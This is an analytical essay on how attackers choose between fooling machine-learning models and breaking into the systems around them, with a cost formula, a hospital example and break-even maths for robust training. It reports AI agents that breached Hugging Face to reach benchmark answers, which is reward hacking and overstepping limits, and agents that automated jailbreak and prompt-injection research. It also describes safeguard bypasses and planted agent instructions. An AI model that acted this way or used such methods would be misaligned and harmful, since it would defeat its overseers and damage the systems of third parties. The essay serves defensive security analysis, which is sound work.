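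Attackers have occasionally used system-level access to make an AI misbehave. In July 2025, someone with an overly powerful GitHub token added code to an extension for Amazon's coding assistant. The code was meant to start an AI agent on users' machines with instructions to delete their files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered version four days later, but a syntax error stopped the code from running. The attacker wanted the agent to take harmful actions rather than misclassify something, and tampering with the software was a direct way to achieve that.

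A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 combined both approaches. Its members collected publicly exposed customer credentials and used them to enter accounts on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. The credentials gave them access to the models but did not remove the safeguards, so they also built tools to bypass the safeguards so that users could make sexual images of celebrities.

An attacker can also steal a model through either its answers or the servers that hold it. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to train their own models on Claude's answers. Copying the model file would have given them the model itself instead of an imitation, but they would have had to break into a well-guarded network. Well-resourced organisations may therefore prefer querying even on this scale, although the records do not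 show whether any of the three companies considered a break-in.

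## Comparing the cost of each route from the same starting access

The incident records show which routes attackers took, but not the resources other routes would have required. No published study seems to have measured this on a working product by giving two attackers the same goal and initial access. The closest is the work of Evtimov and colleagues, who had full access to deployed systems and could try any route.

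### What full access to deployed systems revealed

The team, most of whom worked at Microsoft, examined machine learning systems with millions of users. They included specialists in machine learning theory, systems security and the reliability of large systems. They developed attacks on their own organisation's products, so they didn't have to break in or guess how anything worked.

The weaknesses Evtimov and colleagues found were often in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. For example, a service might use one model to check that a photograph shows a genuine document and another to read the name on it. If the first model accepts an invalid image, the second receives input its developers didn't prepare it for, and an attacker who designed the image may then control the final result. Even an image that is merely odd can make the system behave in ways that reveal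 how it works, which helps the attacker with the next attempt. The researchers point out that making each model more accurate does not fix this kind of flaw.

Apruzzese and colleagues describe two attacks that succeeded even though the model was right. In one, preprocessing changed the picture's content, and the model correctly labelled the altered picture. In the other, researchers showed self-driving cars flat "phantom" human figures. The cars stopped as intended, because the developers had designed them to be cautious about anything shaped like a person.

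Evtimov and colleagues report, without giving a success rate, that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt even when they knew every software component and the model's architecture, parameters and configuration. White-box attacks on a model alone can succeed every time in laboratory tests, so the rest of the system evidently makes a large difference.

They also judged that unsophisticated attacks were more probable than adversarial examples and just as hard to defend against. This is expert opinion, as they did not count attacks or name the products. Their examples of simpler attacks are mostly misleading inputs, such as a replaced image or a road sign projected onto a wall. Their judgment is therefore at least as much evidence for the likelihood of hand-made evasion as for that of break-ins.

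They also observed two things that affect how long an attack remains useful. The checks meant to reject invalid inputs were less robust than the models behind them. Models were also slow to update, because other software depended on outputs in the old form, and some systems had to run old and new versions side by side for a while. A trick that works on such a model may keep working for a long time, so the attacker can spread the effort of finding it over many uses.

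### A formula for the cost of one success

Evtimov and colleagues recommend weighing what an attacker stands to gain against what the attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues add that being caught is part of the cost, and suggest estimating human effort from the time it takes to write an attack's code. The formula below puts these items in one sum. It is a bookkeeping device made for this comparison and does not come from the literature:

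cost per success = F/m + (v + dL)/s

F is the one-time preparation effort, and m is the number of successes the attacker wants from it. Each attempt takes effort v and has a chance d of getting the attacker caught, which causes a loss of L. The success rate per attempt is s, so one success takes 1/s attempts on average. F, v and L must be in the same unit, here person-days.

The formula leaves out the attacker's gain because two routes to the same goal bring the same gain. A rational attacker would still take neither route if the cheaper one cost more than success was worth.

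### The hospital example

Suppose a records clerk at a hospital like the one in Pennsylvania wants to keep fatty-liver findings out of certain patients' reports, perhaps because they are applying for life insurance. The clerk's login allows importing scans from outside clinics and amending finished reports. The clerk could perturb a scan before importing it, so that the model measures the liver incorrectly, or could wait for the report and delete the finding.

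All the figures in this example are invented. Perturbing a scan takes 20 days of preparation, because the clerk has to train a substitute model and learn how the software selects scans. It works one time in three, about the rate Raff and colleagues quote for attackers with partial knowledge. The clerk is rarely caught, because importing scans is part of the job and the change is faint. Editing the report takes a day to learn and nearly always works, but the system logs each amendment, and the report no longer matches the images.

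| | Perturbing scans | Editing records |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation (F) | 20 | 1 |
| Cost per attempt (v) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Chance of being caught per attempt (d) | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Loss if caught (L) | 50 | 50 |
| Success rate (s) | 1/3 | 0.9 |
| Cost per success, if the clerk wants one | 23.6 | 12.2 |
| Two | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Three | 10.3 | 11.6 |
| Ten | 5.6 | 11.3 |

For a single success, perturbing comes to 20 + (0.2 + 0.02 × 50) ÷ (1/3) = 23.6 person-days, and editing comes to 1 + (0.1 + 0.2 × 50) ÷ 0.9 = 12.2, about half as much. At three successes, editing has the higher total, because the clerk spreads perturbing's 20 days of preparation over more scans but runs the same high risk with every edit.

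The example is consistent with Raff and colleagues' view that editing a record takes much less effort than perturbing a scan. Excluding the risk of being caught, one edit takes about 1.1 person-days and one successful perturbation takes 20.6. When that risk is included, perturbing takes less effort for repeated use, but only because of the assumed difference in detection.

If edits were as hard to detect as perturbations (d = 0.02), editing would always take less work. A single edit would take 2.2 person-days, while perturbations would take at least 3.6 each, however many the attacker made. With the other figures unchanged, perturbing could take less work than editing only if the hospital caught more than about 6% of edits.

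The comparison also depends heavily on what the attacker has to lose. The clerk could lose a job and face prosecution, while a criminal abroad might lose only a stolen login worth five days' work (L = 5). At that value, editing takes less total work until the attacker wants nearly 60 successes. Foreign intruders may therefore have good reason to prefer crude methods that would be reckless for an insider.

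The formula also assumes that an attacker who is caught takes the loss and continues, which a clerk probably could not do. If one detection ends the scheme, the chance of reaching three successes without being caught is about 84% for perturbing and 48% for editing. These figures assume that attempts are independent and that failed attempts are as likely to be noticed as successful ones. An attacker who needs all three findings to disappear might prefer perturbing for that reason alone.

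### The price of a missing login

An employee of an outside clinic who can only send scans to the hospital can still perturb them with the same assumed effort, but must first steal a login or break in to edit a report. For a single success, editing still takes less work overall only if the break-in takes less than about 11.4 person-days, the difference between 23.6 for perturbing scans and 12.2 for editing a report.

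A break-in could take far less than that, for example at one of the LiteLLM gateways that accepted the example password, or far more.

### The cheaper route by access and goal

Bitton and colleagues distinguish 11 kinds of access, from placing an object in front of a sensor to controlling the whole pipeline, and separately list six grades of attacker knowledge. The table below uses the five broader levels of initial access and shows which route looks cheapest for each of three goals.

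A dagger (†) marks a judgement. For every other cell, attackers have used the route for that goal in a real incident. This shows that the route was practical but does not prove that the alternatives would have cost more.

| Initial access | One wrong prediction | Repeated wrong predictions | Keys or computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending inputs | Hand-made evasion, as on the phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues examined | A reusable hand-made trick, like the game text that fooled Cylance in a researchers' test; a perturbation if there is no such trick † | A flaw in an exposed server, as in the MLflow attacks |
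| Controlling the scene or camera feed | A disguise or a replaced feed, as in the wig and tax-invoice frauds | The same; the man with the wigs filed at least 180 claims | An ordinary break-in, since control of the picture hardly helps † |
| Writing to a data source | A direct edit, which Raff and colleagues also judge easier than a perturbation † | Direct edits if nobody checks them, perturbed records if somebody does † | An instruction planted where an AI agent will read it, as at Cline |
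| Holding a valid credential | A direct edit of the result or record † | A changed rule or system prompt, if the account allows it † | The credential itself, as in the resale of access to language models |
| Running code on the host | A changed result, as in Obsidian Security's demonstration † | A changed threshold, prompt or output † | Copied keys and cryptocurrency miners, as in the intrusions Microsoft investigated |

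Eight of the 15 cells are judgements, and six of those concern attackers causing wrong predictions when they can write to the data, log in or run code. Very few real intruders are known to have used such access to falsify a model's answers, though a false answer is less likely to be noticed than a stolen key.

Only two cells in the table contain a perturbation, both for repeated use. The one in the top row depends on the service returning answers that the attacker can learn from. Untargeted attacks on some commercial services now take about 20 queries, so a perturbation may be the cheaper choice more often than past incidents suggest. Apruzzese and colleagues warn against assuming that a weak attacker will use a sophisticated method when a simple one would achieve the same goal, but their warning applies best where somebody already knows a simple method.

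The general ranking can be wrong for a particular product. Bitton and colleagues extended an existing tool that draws attack graphs, which are maps of how an intruder could move from one foothold to the next. Earlier versions treated a file of training data like any other file, although changing it can alter decisions made on other machines. The extended tool puts conventional attacks and attacks on models in the same graph. A company could use it to see, for example, how many steps an intruder would need to get from a clerk's login to the model file.

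### When evasion costs less

An attacker who controls only inputs has the clearest reason to choose evasion. The patient in the scanner, the spammer with an account and the person in front of an identity check can already try it. A break-in would take extra effort and would usually be a more obvious crime. Hand-made evasion will often be enough, so this is a stronger reason to attack through the input than to compute perturbations.

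Evasion also has an advantage when the developer ships the model to users. A method that works on the attacker's own copy of an antivirus product probably works on every customer's copy too, so m may be in the thousands and the preparation per success becomes tiny. To get the same result through infrastructure, an attacker would have to tamper with each customer's computer, or break into the vendor and change an update. Raff and colleagues say that attacks on the model itself deserve most attention in two situations, when the model is shipped to users and after it has leaked in a breach.

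The vendor can reduce m by changing the model. Raff and colleagues suggest retraining it regularly, for example every quarter, so that attacks stop working and the attacker has to prepare again. If the hospital clerk could use a perturbation method only twice before each retraining, every success would take 13.6 person-days however long the scheme ran, and editing would still take less work.

Careful guarding and logging can also make evasion the better choice, since they raise the risk of changing a record or a rule much more than the risk of submitting an ordinary-looking file. But a hospital can also monitor the system's inputs. At a success rate of one in three, the clerk makes three attempts for each success on average, and each attempt could attract attention. If the hospital caught about 7% of these attempts instead of 2%, perturbing would lose its advantage at any number of successes.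 The lockout that Evtimov and colleagues recommend would also increase the penalty for failed attempts.

### AI and the cost of breaking in

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. VulnCheck, a company that tracks them, counted more than 100,000 flaws newly assigned CVE numbers between January and mid-November 2026. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reports for the French technology site Clubic that this is over twice the total for 2025, and that VulnCheck believes researchers found most of these flaws with AI's help. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

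If the number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. Other counts show a smaller rise. Cisco's security researchers found that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws rose 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*), so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. The three organisations count different things, so the true increase is uncertain.

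Attackers have so far made little use of the flaws that AI is known to have found. In July 2026, The Next Web reported that VulnCheck had identified 1,061 of them and that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. In 2025, attackers exploited a similar share of flaws in general, 422 of more than 40,000, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*. A VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). However, a criminal who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to report it or credit the tool, so the 1,061 came mainly from people who wanted the flaws fixed.

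AI may help attackers more after a flaw becomes public. Google's researchers think attackers may be using language models to compare software before and after a patch, work out what the patch fixed, and attack anyone who has not installed it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast flaws are found and exploited. An adviser at the security firm Recorded Future, quoted by Carrier Management (2026), said the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw fell from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026.

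Those two days matter to a company that patches its servers within a day or two, but make little difference to owners who are months behind, as many n8n users are.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the clearest demonstration that AI can carry out an entire attack. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports that the agents were working on a benchmark with reduced safeguards and went looking for its solutions. They exploited previously unknown flaws to get past network restrictions, compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's servers, and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Carrier Management cites a Bloomberg report that the breach took hours and would probably have taken a person weeks.

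That comparison is an estimate, and few criminals have OpenAI's models without their usual safeguards. Still, the incident shows that the labour needed for a break-in can fall steeply. The agents tried to get a good score by attacking the computers that held the answers.

### AI and the cost of attacking the model

AI agents can also write adversarial attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents papers proposing defences against adversarial examples, along with the code, and asked them to produce images that beat the defences. Other researchers had rewritten 24 of the 75 defences as tidy teaching exercises. The remaining 51 came as the messy code originally published by researchers.

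An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 75% of the time on the exercises but only 13% on the published code. The agent that did best on the published code succeeded 21% of the time there and 54% on the exercises. Giving an agent the paper describing a successful attack on the defence did not improve its results much. These figures date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to current models, which are far better at working with unfamiliar code.

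A year later, for *Claudini* (2026), researchers had AI agents develop new white-box attacks on language models by repeatedly writing, testing and improving them. The resulting methods beat all of the more than 30 existing ones, both at getting models to answer requests they should refuse and at getting them to obey planted instructions. They also worked on other models and tasks. The paper calls these results a lower bound on what research agents can do.

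Attacks on models suit automation by agents because an agent gets a score after every attempt and can keep whatever raises it. An agent attacking its own copy of a model can also fail thousands of times without anyone noticing. Someone probing a hospital's live server can't fail that often unnoticed, although an agent can practise on a private copy of the same software.

Carlini and colleagues say that experts generally consider defences against adversarial examples much easier to break than traditional security systems. Researchers often break eight or more defences in one paper, because breaking a single one hardly counts as a research result. Ordinary software can still be the easier target in practice, because the two claims assume different access. The agents in the benchmark had the defence's code and the model. An attacker outside a hospital doesn't have either, and neither study shows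 that an agent can cheaply obtain a private model's parameters.

AI mainly reduces F, the preparation term in the cost formula. If it cut preparation to a tenth for both of the clerk's options and changed nothing else, a single success would cost 5.6 person-days by perturbing and 11.3 by editing, so perturbing would cost less from the start. The cost of editing would barely fall because nearly all of it comes from the risk of being caught.

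For the employee at the outside clinic, which route takes less work depends on which preparation AI speeds up. If stealing a login takes 30 person-days, the first edit takes 42.2 person-days in total and perturbing takes 23.6. If AI cuts the theft to three person-days but does not help with the perturbation, the first edit takes 15.2 person-days, less than perturbing. If AI cuts all the preparation on both routes to a tenth, perturbing again takes less work, at 5.6 person-days compared with 14.3 for the first edit.

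AI could also change the chance of being caught. A hospital might use it to check every amended report against the images, which would expose more edits, or an intruder might use it to make an edit look routine. There seem to be no published measurements of how often hospitals notice edited reports or perturbed scans. As both attacks take less work to prepare, the cost comparison depends more on how often each is noticed.

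## When making the model itself robust is worth the cost

A company that fears evasion can try to make its model *robust*, so that small, deliberate changes to an input seldom alter the answer. The usual method is *adversarial training*, in which the developer computes changes meant to fool the model during training and trains it on the altered inputs with their correct labels. This takes more computing, and the resulting model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs because it stops relying on weak patterns that help prediction but that an attacker can exploit. Raff and colleagues calculate how much accuracy a company can lose before robustness stops being worthwhile.

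### The break-even condition

Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of all inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. An ordinary error costs cₙ and an error caused by an attack costs cₐ. Suppose that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model errs on attacked inputs only as often as on any others. The two models cost the same when

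cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = (1 − A + z)(cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

The left side adds the ordinary model's normal errors to the successful attacks. The right side applies the robust model's error rate to every input. Subtracting (1 − A)(cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp) from both sides leaves

cₐpA = z(cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

If all errors cost the same, this reduces to z = pA, so robust training is worthwhile only if z is below pA. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the limit is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must keep at least 94.05% accuracy. Counting errors gives the same answer. In 10,000 inputs, the ordinary model makes 495 errors on normal inputs and fails on all 100 attacks, for a total of 595 errors, or 5.95%.

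Attacks can cost far more than ordinary errors. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan approved by mistake: an honest customer may return the money, while a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. For unequal costs, the limit is

z = cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

For a model with 95% accuracy, this gives the following limits, in percentage points:

| Attacks as a share of inputs | Attack costs the same as an ordinary error | 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
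|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0095 | 0.095 | 0.94 |
| 0.1% | 0.095 | 0.94 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 |

At the last figure, a loss of 48 points, the robust model would be right about 47% of the time, which is worse than random guessing on a yes-or-no question. The formula only compares two models, so it can favor one that is too inaccurate to deploy. A company in that position probably shouldn't let either model decide alone.

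The formula also overstates the benefit of robust training, because many attacks still succeed against real robust models. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a label-only attack succeeded within 1,000 queries on 97.5% of images against an ordinary classifier and on about half against one trained on adversarial examples. If s and s′ are those two success rates, all errors are equally harmful, and the model answers correctly whenever an attack fails, the limit becomes z = p(s − s′)/(1 − p). With attacks at 1% of inputs, that is about 0.48 percentage points, half the original limit.

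### Adding the cost of training

Let D be the extra cost of robust training divided by the number of predictions the model will make. If every error costs the same amount c, robust training is worth its cost only if c is greater than D/(pA − z). Raff and colleagues reach the same result, but the equation they print just before it has a minus sign between the costs of ordinary errors and attacks where the derivation needs a plus. The error appears in both the 2023 preprint and the version published in 2025, but it must be a misprint, since the printed equation would lead to a different result.

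One estimate puts the computing cost of robust training at 100 to more than 1,000 times that of ordinary training. Suppose a model costs $10,000 to train and its robust version costs $1 million. Spread over 10 million predictions, the extra $990,000 is 9.9 cents per prediction. If A and p are 95% and 1% as before, and the robust model loses half a point of accuracy (z = 0.005), then pA − z is 0.0045, and an error must cost at least $22 for robust training to be worth it. If the model loses 0.95 points or more, robust training isn't worth it however much an error costs.

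The multiple comes from a 2018 paper and looks high for many uses. Ten perturbation steps per training input would require about 11 times as many passes through the network, although robust models may also need to be larger or train for longer.

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build a robust model now. One reason they give is that robustness helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, but this does not follow from their formula, in which the saving, c(pA − z), grows with A for a given z. Their conclusion depends mainly on how small p is, and their values for p are judgements such as "low" and "medium", not measurements.

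### The case for securing the system first

Cheaper controls can reduce p, the share of inputs that are attacks. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a credit card or a security key before anyone can use the model, adding hand-written rules, and investigating odd behaviour, such as a translation customer who appears to live in France but never translates French. If a sign-up requirement cut attacks from 1% of inputs to 0.1%, the most accuracy worth giving up for robustness would fall from 0.95 points to under 0.1, and a robust model that loses half a point would no longer be worth building. A sign-up requirement inconveniences honest users somewhat, but it also hinders hand-made evasion, which training against small perturbations may not affect at all.

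Security staff also have other attacks to stop. Apruzzese and colleagues report that, in the exchange with Biggio, Sophos's Konstantin Berlin asked why the company should prioritize adversarial examples when many attacks that were more common already got past its detection. They recommend estimating an attack's likelihood from its cost and benefit to the attacker, multiplying that by the damage, and only then deciding whether a countermeasure is worth its cost.

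Surveys of breaches support securing access and configuration first. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) describes a study of 602 organisations that had data breaches. About one in five reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), the most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%).

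IBM also reports that only 40% of organisations used access controls on AI models and data, which provides a baseline for the 92%. If the two figures measure the same thing, about 4% of organisations with controls had an AI-related breach, compared with about 31% of those without. However, some organisations may have noticed they lacked controls only after the breach, and IBM sells security products. A study of data breaches would also miss most evasion attacks, since a misclassified image exposes no data.

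The most expensive AI incidents in the study were prompt injection and model inversion, which both attack the model itself and cost about $6 million per incident on average. In model inversion, an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers. Adversarial training against small perturbations is not designed to stop either kind of attack.

Raff and colleagues also see robustness as a second line of defence for a company whose model has leaked in a break-in. The company can't take back the copy even after it removes the intruder from its servers.

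### What practitioners know and allow

In 2020, practitioners had done little to defend against these attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with staff at 28 organisations. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their models, and only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem. When asked which attack would affect them most, ten chose poisoning and two chose adversarial examples. None chose the software supply chain, which attackers later used to reach LiteLLM's users, so the rankings were a poor forecast of later attacks.

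Awareness seems to have grown since then. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*, which covers IBM's 2025 study, reports that four in five organisations were assessing the risk of evasion attacks on AI models. The figure doesn't measure how good those assessments were.

The best evidence on exposure comes from *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 271 people who work with AI about what outsiders could access. Only 4.1% described a system where outsiders could both access the model and submit inputs, as white-box evasion requires. Another 34.6% let outsiders submit inputs but kept the model private. Grosse and colleagues suggest that this limited access may partly explain why so few incidents are on record.

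They also found that research papers tend to assume a moderate number of queries, while real systems either allow very few or set no limit. Eight of the 11 query attacks they compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range, while 15.6% allowed fewer than 100 queries and about the same share set no limit. This mismatch matters less than it seems, because an attack that needs 500 queries still works on a system without a limit. The survey dates from 2023, and the newest untargeted attacks, which need about 20 queries, may fit within some of the tighter limits.

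Respondents' knowledge of AI security had no measurable relationship with how much access they allowed. Companies apparently open or close their models for other reasons, so a model that is private today may become public when the company's business changes.

Later evidence on attitudes is thin. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* that concern about these attacks was associated with a background in security, but not with one in machine learning. However, they surveyed only 12 professionals, and the two results for security would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for running six tests.

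### The worst-case argument and other replies

Those who want robust models now can object that p is a guess. A company can measure its model's accuracy, but next year's share of attacks depends on what unknown attackers do. Testing against an attacker who knows everything doesn't require estimating p.

A defence should be tested against attackers who adapt to it. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, recount how early defences worked against known attacks but failed once attackers took them into account. Researchers then turned to *certified* defences, which come with a proof that no change within a set limit can alter the model's answer, but which often reduce accuracy and add complexity. A company can use the certificate to see what protection it is getting, but not to judge whether anyone will attack, and the proof doesn't cover changes beyond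 the limit, such as a cropped logo.

A second reply is that attackers will adapt. Raff and colleagues accept that if companies improve only their ordinary security, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest route, so robustness belongs in long-term plans. That seems right, but it may take a long time, because attackers still have plenty of unpatched servers to choose from. Even a model that resists every small perturbation remains open to hand-made evasion. The argument supports preparing, for example by keeping a tested robust version ready, more than deploying one everywhere today.

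Keeping the model secret is also a weak defence, by Kerckhoffs's principle. A company can replace a stolen key in minutes, but it has to train another model to replace a leaked one. Even before a leak, secrecy protects some systems more than others. Perturbations computed on public models were much more successful against GPT-5 than against production cars. A company whose model resembles a public one should assume that secrecy gives it little protection.

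The lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence too, since successful evasions rarely leave a trace. Mink and colleagues also found that almost none of the 21 data scientists and engineers they interviewed had tested a model against attacks before release, and none monitored a model for them. Although their lack of interest may have been reasonable, since many worked on things like sales forecasts that few outsiders would want to distort, their companies would still have struggled to notice an attack.

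Poor records make p uncertain, but not necessarily large. Raff and colleagues recommend carefully labelling a random sample of predictions to check them. The checker only has to recognise wrong answers, not perturbations, so the sample's error rate gives a rough upper limit on the share of predictions that were successfully attacked. If the model is normally wrong 5% of the time, that limit is too high to tell us much until somebody examines the errors one by one.

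### Models that need robustness now

The case for making the model itself robust is strongest when the model must accept hostile inputs and attackers can study it privately. Antivirus software is the clearest example, as the Cylance bypass showed. The vendor can't control who writes the files its product scans, and anyone can buy a copy. Raff and colleagues, who are sceptical about most other cases, call robust methods one of the only viable options here.

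General adversarial training may not be the best method for such a product. Raff and colleagues point out that defences built around a specific problem can be stronger and cheaper, and cite work on malware. In one such design, added content can raise a file's suspicion score but never lower it. Suppose a file scores 4 for suspicious features, and an ordinary model subtracts 0.5 for each harmless-looking string. Adding ten strings from a game lowers the score to −1. The restricted model subtracts nothing, so the score stays at 4. However, it also can't use real signs of harmlessness, so it may raise more false alarms.

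The break-even formula treats all lost accuracy alike, so it can permit too many false alarms. If attacks make up 5% of files and A is 95%, the formula allows a loss of 4.75 points, or 4,750 extra errors in 100,000 files. If 90,000 of the files are harmless and all the extra errors fall on them, the detector wrongly flags another 5.3% of them. The 2020 malware contest that Apruzzese and colleagues describe accepted only detectors that flagged at most 1% of harmless files. A vendor should therefore assign separate costs to missed malware and false alarms.

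The vendor's costs may also be a poor guide to whether robust training is worthwhile. Apruzzese and colleagues note that when ransomware gets past a detector and the customer pays, the vendor usually loses very little, because its contract or insurer protects it. Robust training could therefore be worth the money for customers but seem a waste to the vendor paying for it. To get it, customers would have to ask for it or make the vendor liable.

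Raff and colleagues extend the recommendation to governments and their suppliers, to banks and other high-reward targets, and to companies whose models go into other companies' products. These categories are a little broad because they describe organisations rather than models. A bank's internal forecast of cash demand doesn't need the same protection as the model that checks a stranger's identity document. Even for the identity check, a cryptographic key may be a better use of money.

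The liver model in Pennsylvania is near the other end of the scale, because its scans come from the hospital's own machines and a radiologist can check the outlines. If one scan in 10,000 were an attack, the model were 95% accurate and a successful attack did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, robustness would be worth losing at most 0.94 percentage points of accuracy, whereas putting a password on the archive would not reduce accuracy at all.
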